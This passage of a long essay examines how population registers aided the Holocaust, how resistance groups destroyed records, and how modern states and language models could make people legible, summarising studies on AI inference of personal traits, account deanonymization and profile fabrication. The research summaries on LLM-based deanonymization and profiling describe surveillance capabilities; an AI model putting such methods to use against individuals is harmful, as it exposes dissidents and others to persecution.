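| Partial, or only after killing had begun | 50% (Romania) | 95% (Latvia) | 70% |
| None | Under 10% (Denmark) | 90–100% (three other territories) | 81% |

The slope is the opposite of what both hypotheses predict. Each step away from full registration is associated with a death rate 10.6 percentage points higher. The p-value is 0.196, so chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep, in either direction, about one time in five. This comparison contradicts the idea that registration was necessary, since nearly all Jews died in several territories without it.

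The idea that registration was useful is harder to reject with only 21 cases. The slope and p-value imply a 95 percent range of roughly −6 to +27 points per step. The data are therefore compatible with full registration having raised the death rate by about 12 points compared with none, or having lowered it by more than 50. The gap between full and no registration would have needed to be about 33 points to be statistically significant, and a much smaller effect could still have caused tens of thousands of deaths.

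Tammes presents the data cautiously, and they have other weaknesses. The death rates are less accurate where nobody registered the Jewish population, because historians have to estimate how many Jews lived there before the killing. A larger problem is that the occupiers didn't choose at random where to register people.

### Killing without lists

In the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus, German killing squads and their helpers murdered most of the more than two million Jewish victims in or near the places where they lived. German troops took Riga, the Latvian capital, on 1 July 1941, and the killing began within days. The occupiers registered the city's Jews only in September, to move them into a ghetto. Tammes thinks that until then they probably relied on Latvian nationalists and local policemen to find Jews. In Vilnius, the occupiers demanded a list of Jewish residents from the Jewish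 Council but never received one. They set up the ghetto anyway and estimated its population from the number of ration cards.

Neighbours could supply much of what a register would have contained. A survivor from Kavala said the registration there had been unnecessary because everyone knew who was Jewish. In Bucharest and other Romanian towns, Christians marked their houses with a cross or the letter "C", which exposed the unmarked houses. Scott calls people who supply such local knowledge local trackers, and here they were willing to help the killers. Fein's research indicates that most territories without full registration had stronger antisemitism. In Lithuania and Poland, Jews also lived close together.

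Registration could be associated with lower death rates even if it helped the killers, because they had less need of lists where they had enough willing informers, and those were also the places where they killed the largest share of the Jewish population. It would be fairer to compare territories where the occupiers used similar methods. Denmark was the only country in north-western Europe without registration and had by far the lowest death rate, but one country is not enough to settle the question.

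Registration also did not guarantee a high death rate. Bulgaria registered its Jews and made them wear a star, but the course of the war and a change in government prevented the planned deportations from Sofia. In Rome in October 1943, the SS officer Theodor Dannecker had a stolen list of the Jewish community's members, a list of names from the interior ministry and a map of the city. But rumours of the raid had spread for days, and many people had left or gone into hiding.

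In Norway, by contrast, the records led quickly to arrests. Jews had to fill in a form in February 1942. When the police began seizing people in the streets that September, hundreds fled to Sweden. Soon afterwards the authorities ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to report their address, and police used these addresses to arrest more than 500 people.

### Comparing towns

Tammes considers the differences between Dutch municipalities stronger evidence against the claim that registration was useful. He and Croes had earlier calculated the survival rates of Jews in 306 municipalities. By province, the rates ranged from 20 percent in Drenthe to 56 percent in Zeeland, although all the municipalities kept the same kind of register and cooperated. Some municipalities in Zeeland had started listing Jews in June 1940, before anyone ordered them to. However, the Zeeland rate is based on only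 174 people.

This argument is weaker than he suggests. A condition that is the same everywhere can't explain differences between places, but it may still affect all of them. If every house in a town is made of wood, the wood doesn't explain why only some burned down, but a town built of brick might have lost fewer. The Dutch comparison does refute the belief that Jews were doomed once they had registered. Croes draws this narrower conclusion and adds that registration could at best make persecution easier to carry out.

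Belgian cities are more informative because the quality of their records differed. About 65 percent of the Jews in Antwerp died, compared with 42 percent in Charleroi, 37 percent in Brussels and 35 percent in Liège. All four cities registered their Jewish residents, but Antwerp hired forty temporary staff and copied changes of address into its Jewish register every day. The historian Lieven Saerens partly attributes Antwerp's higher death rate to its earlier registration of Jewish foreigners and its more careful records of who had collected a yellow star. Two other historians point out that Antwerp's police were also less reluctant than Brussels's to help round up Jews. A city government eager to help the occupier is likely to produce both good lists and willing policemen, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

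The conduct of the police mattered in the Netherlands too. Croes and Tammes analysed 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents and found that a smaller share of Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German. Having a pro-German mayor made no significant difference. A larger share survived where more Jews had converted to Christianity, perhaps because converts could put others in touch with people willing to hide them.

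Registers were less useful for finding people who had left their recorded address. Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding and that at least 12,000 of them were caught. In Belgium a similar number hid, but the police and their helpers caught at most 8,240. Bounty hunters made some of the Dutch arrests. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis, the Kolonne Henneicke, caught about 8,370 Jews, at least some of whom were in hiding. So part of the difference between the two countries arose after people had gone into hiding, when address lists were less useful.

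None of these comparisons measures how much effort the occupiers saved, which matters most for the claim that legibility makes capture easier. Bakker (2020), in *Afrekening met de 'Nederlandse paradox' in de Holocaust*, writes that fewer than 2,000 German administrators were enough to run the Netherlands. He also quotes Willy Lages, who headed the deportation office in Amsterdam, as saying after the war that without the Dutch police the Germans would have met less than a tenth of their targets. Lages was a war criminal with an interest in spreading the blame. If he was even roughly right, the occupiers depended on Dutch policemen as well as on Dutch records.

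### Destroying and withholding records

Moving records out of reach can stop a captor from using them. In 1943 the Germans decided to deport the roughly 8,000 Jews of Denmark but had no list of them. At the end of August three men stole papers from the office of the lawyer who chaired the Jewish community, and on 17 September German soldiers raided the community's own offices. They found little, because the community's board had sent its files to the regional and national archives nine days earlier. Someone then leaked the plan, a rabbi told his congregation to spread the warning, and boats took about 7,200 people to Sweden. Moving the files helped, but without the leak and a safe country nearby it might only have delayed the arrests.

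Destroying a list doesn't protect people for long if the new ruler can frighten them into supplying the information again, as happened in Athens. Italian forces destroyed their lists of the city's Jews when they withdrew in 1943. The Germans told the Jewish community to provide a new list, but Rabbi Elia Barzilai and the community's leaders refused. A German general then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue. The Germans deported Jews from the city in March 1944.

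The best-known attack on a register took place in Amsterdam on 27 March 1943. By then many Jews and resistance members carried forged identity cards, which officials could expose by checking them against the register. The Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* describes how nine members of a resistance group entered the building dressed as policemen or in plain clothes, overpowered the guards, emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor and set off explosives. Sympathetic firemen deliberately arrived late and used as much water as they could.

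The fire destroyed only about 15 percent of the records. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* explains that many cards survived because they were tightly packed, although water ruined a few thousand more documents. The attack did more good than these figures suggest, because the disorder kept the office from using the register for a long time and let officials in contact with the resistance insert false entries. But it came more than eight months after the deportations began. The Germans found the group with the help of an informer and shot twelve people for taking part.

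In April 1944, at the resistance's request, British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that housed Lentz's inspectorate and the central copy of the records. According to Bakker, they chose a working day because the cabinets would be open. The raid killed 62 people and burned only part of the archive, though that part included most of the original forms on which Jews had registered. It came too late to help the people the Germans had already deported.

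Other resistance members tried to exploit the system instead of destroying it. In January 1944, a group that included an employee of Tilburg's population office stole 105,000 of the seals that people needed on their identity cards. The Regionaal Archief Tilburg notes that nobody could get a new ration document and buy food without a seal. People in hiding could use the stolen seals at once, whereas burning a card helped only if no other office had a copy. In Norway in 1944, the resistance attacked the offices and records of a labour draft to prevent the authorities from calling up young men.

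Officials can also refuse to hand over records. In December 1942 the Germans wanted to use the Dutch population registers to call up men for work in Germany. Bakker reports that Frederiks, the most senior official at the interior ministry, forbade it and threatened to resign. He thought mayors and clerks wouldn't accept the registers being used to send Dutchmen abroad. Yet his ministry had helped send out the instructions for registering Jews, whose deportation had begun five months earlier, and Bakker says none of the officials who kept the registers had protested. If this account is right, the staff were able to obstruct the transfer of records all along but did so only for people they regarded as their own.

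After the war, the Dutch government ordered municipalities to send the cards marked "J" for destruction. This is an exception to the ratchet that Alston and Carugati describe, in which data outlast the decision to collect them. But some municipalities had kept copies of the lists they gave the police, so Croes and Tammes could study them sixty years later.

### Afghanistan, Myanmar and Ukraine

After a new ruler captures a digital database, it takes much longer to establish how he has used it than to work out how he could. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan's ministries in August 2021, the previous government and its foreign backers had built up large collections of fingerprints and iris scans, as well as payroll records for soldiers and police. That November, Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban were using the old government's employment records to find people to arrest and execute.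 The evidence that they used the biometric systems in the same way is weaker and rests largely on individual accounts. Fighters who already know a former officer's name and village don't need his iris scan to find him, but a scan could expose him at a checkpoint if he fled under another name.

In Myanmar, the generals who seized power in February 2021 had been part of the state for decades, so they inherited working offices as well as files. Large numbers of civil servants went on strike, which made the offices harder to run. Within two weeks of the coup, the generals suspended legal limits on searches and revived a rule that households must report overnight guests. Existing household lists showed who was supposed to live in each house, but the generals also wanted to know who was hiding there. Activists feared the camera systems that the civilian government had begun to install, but the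 household lists were useful to the army too. When it began enforcing conscription in 2024, local officials used them to find men to call up.

Ukraine, which had more warning than most countries, restricted access to important state registers and moved copies of its data to servers abroad when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Copies abroad keep a state running if missiles hit its data centres, but they don't prevent an occupier from reading the paper files in a captured town hall. Russian forces also collected new information at so-called filtration points, where they questioned civilians, took their fingerprints and searched their phones. A phone may reveal its owner's friends and political opinions, which a population register would not, so an occupier who can stop people on the road may not need the register very much.

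### Rule without good records

A ruler who can't identify his opponents can still punish the communities they come from. In *State of Repression* (2018), the political scientist Lisa Blaydes uses the ruling Ba'ath Party's own files to argue that Saddam Hussein's regime in Iraq could punish individuals where it had good information about people. Where it had little, as in much of the Kurdish north, it was more likely to punish whole communities, which united their members against it.

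The difference affects a person's reasons for joining the opposition. Suppose a village has 500 adults, five of whom are rebels. If the police can identify the five, everyone else is safe as long as they stay out of the rebellion. If the army destroys the whole village, staying out protects nobody, and joining the rebels may be safer because they have weapons and hiding places.

Saddam Hussein's forces killed tens of thousands of Kurds in the Anfal campaign of 1988 and destroyed many villages. The Kurds rose again in 1991, after his defeat in Kuwait. Yet he stayed in power until a foreign invasion removed him in 2003, so poor information about part of the population made his rule bloodier but did not end it.

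## Experiments on making people visible to tax and welfare offices

Comparing Antwerp with Brussels can't separate the effect of good lists from that of willing policemen. A randomized trial avoids this problem because researchers randomly choose which officials get better information, while the laws, courts and police stay the same for everyone. If the two groups get different results, the information is the likely cause. Nobody could ethically run such a trial on political repression, but economists have run several on taxes and welfare payments. Most test what happens between reading a record and acting on it.

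### Finding a house and knowing who will pay

A property tax bill in Ghana may give the location of a house as "Opposite Presec School". In *Technology and Tax Capacity*, Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022) surveyed all 216 of the country's local governments and found that only 27 percent of properties in the average district had a number on a named street. Collectors delivered 43 percent of the bills, and owners paid 30 percent of those, so roughly one bill in eight led to a payment.

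In 2021, researchers ran an experiment in Madina, a municipality in Ghana's Greater Accra region. Its 56 tax collectors each had six weeks to deliver about 145 bills and collect the money, mostly in cash, for a commission of 8 percent. Half of them, chosen at random, received a tablet that showed their own location and that of any property on their list. The tablet's map came from aerial photographs and visits to the properties.

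By the end, the collectors with tablets had delivered 27 percent more bills than the others and collected 103 percent more tax. Both differences were statistically significant, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were so few collectors. A smaller pilot in 2019 had found increases of 32 and 79 percent, respectively. In a separate survey of 4,334 households, only the difference in payments was significant, not the difference in deliveries.

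The tablet showed collectors where people lived but not whether they could pay. It helped them find out by saving time. A collector without a tablet would have needed about nine weeks to deliver every bill. Collectors with tablets spent 63 percent less time on each delivery and used the extra time to go back and talk to owners. They learned who had money and who understood the tax, then concentrated on the owners most likely to pay. They could not have worked this out from the bill or the look of the house, which accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in these characteristics within an area. In a model that Dzansi and colleagues fitted to the data, the tablet raises collections by 46 percent if collectors keep to their old routines and by 77 percent if they change how they spend their time.

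The city chiefs of Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had this kind of knowledge from the start. *Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) examines a tax campaign covering 45,162 properties, in which neighbourhoods were randomly assigned to chiefs or state agents. Where chiefs collected the tax, the share of owners who paid was 3.2 percentage points higher and revenue was 44 percent higher. In some other neighbourhoods, state agents consulted the chief before collecting the tax themselves. The results there suggest that chiefs did better because they knew whom to visit rather than because they were more persuasive at the door.

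The chiefs could therefore pass on their advantage in a conversation, if they chose to. The collectors in Madina managed without a chief, but it took them weeks of visits, and the tablet contained nothing about who was likely to pay. The municipality moves collectors to a new area after each campaign, so their successors presumably had to start again. The map was easier to hand over. Seventeen of the 56 collectors were new recruits, and the tablets seem to have helped weak and strong collectors alike, which is limited evidence that newcomers could use a register someone else had built.

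Corruption increased in both places. Chiefs took more bribes than state agents, though this did not reduce people's trust in the government. In the parts of Madina where collectors had no tablets, 14 percent of households thought collectors asked for unofficial payments or pocketed tax money. The figure was about 12 percentage points higher where collectors had tablets (95 percent interval roughly 4 to 19 points). In a September 2022 draft, Dzansi and colleagues found that better-off households paid more of the tax they owed, while poorer ones paid most of the extra bribes.

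These gains in Madina did not depend on punishment. The municipality took none of the owners in the trial areas to court, and households whose collectors had tablets did not think the government was any more likely to enforce the tax. In the Liberian experiment, by contrast, identifying owners on their tax notices raised payment only if the notice also stated the penalties. This is probably because owners can ignore a letter more easily than a collector who earns a commission and keeps coming back.

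Owners may also pay because they overestimate the state's ability to enforce a tax, but in one experiment correcting that belief did not lead to more resistance. Jensen, Kumar and Poensgen (2026), in *Tax Knowledge in Equilibrium*, offered tax education to randomly chosen property owners and officials in Ghana. The owners learned about the tax, including legal ways to owe less, and talked about it with their neighbours. They also came to think that the government was less able to enforce it. The programme had no effect on what people paid.

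Madina is richer and more urban than most of Ghana, so its results may not hold elsewhere. The International Growth Centre's *Building tax capacity at scale* describes a larger experiment that introduces a similar system across 64 local governments.

### Officials and algorithms

Two trials in Senegal tested whether replacing an official's judgement with a formula makes taxation worse, as we would expect if local knowledge is so useful. They got opposite results.

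The first experiment tested ways of valuing buildings in Dakar, the capital. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and colleagues had estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the city's property owners were in the tax net and that the state collected only 9 percent of the property tax it could have. When the government carried out its first digital property tax census, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly assigned neighbourhoods to valuation methods that relied more on officials or more on an algorithm. They compared the results with values set by real estate assessors. The algorithm's values were significantly more accurate and made the tax fairer, both between owners of similar properties and between owners of cheap and expensive ones.

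On the World Bank's Development Impact blog, Knebelmann explains that officials' discretion helps if they know things about taxpayers that the records lack, but does harm if they have different aims from the government or vary in ability. In Dakar, the harm evidently outweighed the benefit.

In the second trial, reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues had tax inspectors select half of Senegal's annual audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm select the rest. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm selected, which also detected 47 percent less evasion and were less cost-effective. In another version of the paper, the differences are 18 points and 89 percent. The algorithm did worse in both versions, but it is unclear by how much.

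The results probably differ because a building's value depends mostly on visible features such as size and location, whereas people who evade tax try to hide the evasion. An inspector may have heard that a shop is much busier than its accounts show, and a score based on the accounts would miss this. A language model that read complaints, invoices and messages might pick up some of what inspectors hear, but neither trial tested one.

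The audits that never took place are a problem of enforcement. The state had drawn up a list from its records, but its staff did not act on all of it. A captor who took over such a system would depend on the same inspectors, who could drop cases they didn't want to pursue.

### Fingerprints at the welfare office

Welfare offices are a convenient place to check people's identities because recipients come to them, whereas tax offices have to find people. India has experimented with such checks on a very large scale.

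The government of Andhra Pradesh introduced smartcards that used biometric identity checks to pay rural workers and pensioners. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) randomized the rollout across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people in *Building State Capacity*. The government never fully implemented the system, but workers were paid faster and more predictably, and less of the money was lost before it reached them. The 2014 version of *Building State Capacity* reports a statistically significant fall in these losses in both the work and pension programmes. The time workers saved was worth as much as the system cost, and beneficiaries overwhelmingly preferred it to the old one.

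The smartcards identified the beneficiaries, and the people who had been taking their money lost out. As in colonial Mexico, better information helped the centre mainly by letting it control its own intermediaries.

Stricter identity checks in another state, Jharkhand, did more harm. People there had to use Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID, to get subsidized food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) uses randomized and natural experiments to study the change. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The state was also cancelling the ration cards of supposed "ghosts", people who existed only on paper. In a sample survey by the same researchers, close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to the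 Indian news site The Wire.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his co-authors argue that the researchers' summary of these findings is misleading and that the reform brought "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to how the state managed the transition. Both sides accept that eligible people lost benefits, but they disagree about how much the public got in return.

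The mistakes in Jharkhand also suggest how a government could exclude people on purpose. If it required a fingerprint check before handing out food, it could refuse a named opponent at every shop without finding him, though this would matter only if he was poor enough to need the food. Muralidharan and colleagues later advised governments to include offline fallbacks for people the system wrongly excludes. A fallback would also make the system less useful to a captor, because a shopkeeper could serve someone the database had rejected.

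### Moving to the part nobody checks

People can also change what they report when the state has better information about them. In Ecuador, the tax authority compared firms' tax returns with other sources and notified firms whose reported revenue seemed too low. It had not chosen the firms at random, so *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied the results as a natural experiment. Most firms did not respond. Those that did reported more revenue, and if the notice gave a figure, they matched it.

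But these firms also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A firm that reported another $100,000 of sales would therefore report only $4,000 more profit. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it would owe an extra $1,000 instead of $25,000. Firms could offset the extra sales with higher costs because the authority had information about sales but could not easily check costs. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Carrillo and colleagues conclude that such information is unlikely to improve tax collection in low-income economies by itself, but could become more useful as governments learn to check the rest of the return.

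AI that reads invoices might let a tax office check firms' reported costs as well. Firms could then buy false invoices or make more sales in cash, but both take more effort than changing a number on a form. Each check that makes evasion harder can bring in some revenue, even if evasion never stops.

The trials in Ghana and India show that people don't always cancel out the effect of better information. In Madina, bribes to stop a collector's visits increased, but tax payments increased by more than four times as much. In Andhra Pradesh, losses fell even though the people taking the money had reason to look for another method. The results probably differed from those in Ecuador because getting around the new information was easier there. An Ecuadorian firm only had to report a higher cost, whereas someone who wanted to collect a worker's wages in Andhra Pradesh now had to get past a biometric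 check.

### Why political opponents are a different problem

The collectors in Madina had more bills than they could deal with, and they succeeded partly by skipping difficult cases and spending their time on owners who were likely to pay. Security police looking for the organizers of an uprising can't do this, because the people they most want to find are the ones trying hardest to hide. The same information could therefore double a city's tax revenue but lead to few useful arrests.

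Property owners are also easy to find again because their houses don't move, and welfare recipients have a reason to identify themselves. An opponent of the government can move, borrow a phone or stay with friends. Someone who expects prison will also go to much more trouble to hide than an owner who expects a modest tax bill.

Other differences suggest that the trials understate what a captor could do. Only 22 percent of Ghana's local governments had taken any tax defaulter to court in the previous year. A ruler willing to imprison people without trial can make a much stronger threat. Such a ruler also has less reason to worry about mistakes, which were the main objection to the checks in Jharkhand.

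It is unclear whether officials would act on a list of suspected plotters. Senegalese inspectors left some audits undone when the consequence was lost revenue. They might be less willing to ignore a list of plotters if they could be punished for it, or more willing if they knew the people on it. Officials who cooperate with one use of a register may still resist another, as happened in the occupied Netherlands.

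The Madina experiment also lasted only six weeks, under one government. That was long enough for collectors to learn about the owners but gave the owners little time to learn how to avoid them. A captor would have to keep the system working for years as people discovered its gaps.

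## Tests of how well machines read unstructured information

The tax and welfare trials used records with fixed fields, such as an address, a fingerprint or a sales figure. Someone has to choose these fields in advance, and a ruler who later wants other information has to go back and ask for it. The German occupiers of the Netherlands had to do this in 1941, because the municipal cards didn't list anyone's grandparents.

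Letters, telephone calls, photographs and case files have no such fields and contain only what the people who made them had reason to mention. A clerk can search them for anything, but no state could employ enough clerks to reread everything each time a ruler thought of a new category. A language model can do this rereading with little human labor. An occupier who held a population's letters could search them for people who mentioned a Jewish grandmother, but he would miss anyone who never wrote about her. A compulsory form still works better for facts that people rarely put in writing.

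### From a letter to a list

Suppose the police open a letter that reads, "We met at Piet's again on Tuesday. He can't do Fridays now because his shift at the depot starts at six." A model can extract the statements that a man called Piet hosts meetings and that he works an early shift at a depot. Record linkage then compares these statements with other files. If the depot's payroll lists only one Piet on the early shift, the statements go into a profile with his address and tax record. An official can then query all the profiles at once, for example to list the transport workers who hold meetings at home, and can run a different query next year without collecting more data.

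If the payroll has two Piets, the wrong man may end up on the list, and the official who reads it will have no reason to suspect the error. The purpose of the meetings is also missing from the letter, so Piet may be planning a strike or running a choir.

Someone still has to choose the question and the possible answers. If a ministry tells a model to sort letters into "loyal" and "disloyal", a complaint about a late pension has to go into one of the two groups, and a small change in the instruction could move thousands of letters from one to the other. The ministry still puts people into uniform categories, but it does so after they write, and they don't know what the categories are. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* calls what such tools produce a "semblance of legibility", because categories made by AI are concepts and can fit reality as badly as those made by people.

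Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, are more hopeful. They start from Scott's point that large organizations have had to standardize whatever they wanted to see. Numbers and standard categories are "thin" descriptions, which leave out the context that gives an activity its meaning. For example, Trobriand Islanders used to cross dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A table of these trades would not show that the objects gave their owners social standing. An anthropologist can explain this in a "thick" description, which keeps the context in words, but no government has enough anthropologists to describe millions of people. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models can now do part of this work. This might let a hospital, for example, judge its performance by more than its readmission rate.

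Their paper is an argument, not a test, and it depends on whether a model's description really keeps the context or only sounds as if it does. They list five unsolved problems:

- preserving context
- allowing for several interpretations
- combining the experience of insiders with an outsider's distance
- separating what something means from how much of it there is
- recognizing that meanings change

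A hospital that ignored these problems would serve its patients badly, but the secret police could ignore some of them. The police need to know whether the group that meets at Piet's house is a choir, but they don't care what the meetings mean to the people who attend.

### Guessing facts about a writer

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran an early test of how much a model can infer about people from their ordinary posts. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles, read them, and recorded up to eight facts about each writer, including age, sex, location and income. Then they gave the comments to nine models. The best, GPT-4, matched the recorded fact with its first guess 85.5 percent of the time and within three guesses 95.2 percent of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 infers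 that the writer lives in Melbourne, which is known for that traffic manoeuvre.

GPT-4 correctly inferred a writer's sex in 98 percent of cases and location in 86 percent, but income in only 62.5 percent. These figures measure agreement with a careful human reader, because nobody asked the writers. Staab and colleagues took the comments from forums where people were likely to reveal such facts, and counted only labels they were at least "quite certain" of. That left 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160, or about a quarter. So even in this favourable sample, human readers couldn't confidently infer most of the eight facts about a typical writer.

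The main advantage of the models was speed. People took about 112 hours to label the profiles, or 13 minutes each. At that rate, labelling 100 million profiles would take 12,000 people working for a year. Staab and colleagues estimate that people took 240 times as long as the models and cost 100 times as much. Removing obvious clues protected privacy only partly. After a commercial tool had deleted every place name and other identifying detail it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 percent of the time.

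GPT-4 tended to guess "low income" for people who had no income. A clerk with this habit would distort the files of one district, but if a country runs all its files through the same model, the register will understate the number of people with no income everywhere. Officials can correct a consistent mistake more easily than a random one, provided they check a sample against information that didn't come from the model.

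Regional slang can reveal where a writer comes from, but dialect can also make speech harder for machines to understand. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from five large companies on interviews with Americans. The systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, but if a gap remains, a state that listens to calls would miss more of what a minority said and mistakenly accuse more of that minority's members.

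*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) extends this kind of test to posts that combine text and images, and reports that six models clearly outperformed people. Its evidence is weaker than the Reddit study's because the roughly 500 profiles were synthetic and two other models graded the answers.

### Matching accounts to people

Police who learn that an anonymous writer is probably a nurse in her forties from Leeds still don't know whom to arrest. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models can connect an account to a specific person. They found 987 people on the careers site LinkedIn who had linked to their profile from an account on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then mixed those accounts with about 89,000 others. For each person, the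 system had to pick the right account or decline to answer.

Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all matchable people whom it matches correctly. Answering only when the system is confident raises precision but lowers recall. At 99 percent precision, recall was 45.1 percent, so the system correctly matched about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes.

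The system used language models to summarize what each person had revealed, searched for similar accounts, and then had other models compare the most likely pairs. Lermen and colleagues compared it with an older technique that needs its data in a table. To use that technique, they reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. At the same precision, the older technique matched 0.1 percent of people, or one person in the whole sample.

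This comparison comes close to a direct test of legibility without standardization. Models working from descriptions in words identified almost half the sample, using information that was nearly useless for identification when it was recorded in 332 standard fields. Dropping the fields accounted for only part of the gain, since recall was 4.4 percent when the system searched for similar descriptions without having a model compare the candidates.

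Lermen and colleagues also split individual Reddit users' activity in two and tried to match the halves. The table shows recall at 99 percent precision.

| Task | Candidate accounts | Older technique | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to forum account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| A user's earlier Reddit comments to later ones | 10,000 | close to 0% | about 33% |
| Posts in a general film forum to posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

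The film test was hard because the system had only the films people had discussed and their opinions of them. Most users had mentioned very few films in both places. At 90 percent precision, recall was 3.1 percent for people with one film in common and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more. People who write little are therefore much harder to identify than people who write a lot.

Real opponents of a government would be harder to identify than these users, who linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles and weren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for that reason, but they think the rate of false matches should carry over to real cases. Recall also falls as the number of candidates grows. At 90 percent precision, recall in the LinkedIn test was about 55 percent with 89,000 candidates, and they project 27 percent with 100 million.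 That projection is only a rough guide, because it covers a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

A state would also need records to match the accounts against. A careers page describes someone's jobs and education, while a population register may contain only a name, an address and a date of birth. People seldom mention those details in posts about politics, so school and employment records would be more useful to a captor for matching accounts than a perfect census.

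The newest models need less text to identify a writer. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the Reddit account behind 31 percent of comments from the comment alone. It did considerably better than Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. An account name isn't a legal name, and models probably recognize prolific writers more easily than occasional ones. But models also did well on academic peer reviews whose authorship had never been public, so they can't simply have memorized the answers.

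Models did badly at naming authors when AI had apparently written the text. A detection program classed 770 of 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated, and models were right about only 1 to 4 percent of those. The instructions asked for a human author, which may explain part of the failure. Someone who drafts a pamphlet with a chatbot may be hard to recognize by style, though the company that runs the chatbot may know who asked for it.

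### Profiles and invented details

A captor may also start with a name and want to know everything about that person. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches the public web for facts about a person and tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. Starting from each person's name and employer, the system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to collect an average of 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes. Human checkers judged 93 percent of them correct. Human experts found 15 facts in 18 minutes and made no mistakes.

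At 93 percent accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains almost seven false statements. Chen and colleagues chose people with long public records to test the worst case. Most people have fewer publications and professional pages, so a similar search would find less about them and might confuse them with others of the same name.

Models also fill gaps with guesses. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person, such as a software engineer who climbs and owns a cat. They asked each model for something personal, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's home. Another model checked 143,616 claims in the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with 95 percent of the 400 verdicts they checked. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 35 to 49 percent across the 12 models. An unsupported claim could still be true,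 but the model had no basis for it.

The rate depended heavily on the request. It was 27 percent when models suggested a birthday present, which they could base on a known hobby, and 58 percent when they described a home they knew nothing about. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer, with evidence, only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences were wrong. A security service that asks for a full profile of a suspect will therefore get a longer and much less reliable file than one that asks only for what the documents support.

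All 12 models made more unsupported claims about people who fitted a stereotype (45 percent on average) than about people who defied one (37 percent). Shared assumptions like these could put the same wrong detail in the files of thousands of people with the same job.

Such details can also accumulate. In a small pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had models update a file over eight rounds of conversation. Some files grew from three facts to more than 120 inferred attributes. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one person and kept the entry even after that person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Sun and colleagues had instructed the models to keep earlier entries, which probably exaggerated the problem. Still, an official reading such a file would struggle to tell which entries came from the person and which from the model.

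### Handwriting, photographs and satellite images

Many of the files a captor might seize are on paper. Researchers measure transcription by the character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to change, add or delete to correct the transcription, divided by the length of the correct text. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites earlier research that reported error rates of 5 to 7 percent on English manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *METATR* (2026) tests models on documents in many languages and reports higher error rates. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had an error rate of 17.6 percent on print and 28.5 percent on handwriting.

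The difference in error rates is large enough to determine whether files can be joined. Tammes matched names on the Amsterdam list using four letters and a birth date, which come to 12 characters if the date has eight digits. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 6 percent of characters wrong will get all 12 right about 48 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for a model that gets 28.5 percent wrong. Real results would be better, because linkage programs can tolerate a wrong letter or two and mistakes tend to cluster in the worst pages. But a captor with badly transcribed files would still fail to find many people or confuse them with others.

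*ATHAAR* (2026) reports character error rates of 16 to 22 percent for Gemini 3 Flash on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts. The share of wrong words was three to four times as high because a single misplaced dot can make an Arabic word wrong, so a small misreading can matter more than in some other scripts. A program built specifically for historical documents did far worse than Gemini.

Models sometimes read unstructured records more accurately than people do. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) found Gemini 2.5 Pro more accurate than research assistants on 27 of 41 volumes of German patent records from 1877 to 1918. But the model also invented part of one patent's title and left out a legal claim from another. Police files often have long pages and complicated layouts, which sharply increased weaker models' errors in *Evaluating LLMs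 for Historical Document OCR* (2025).

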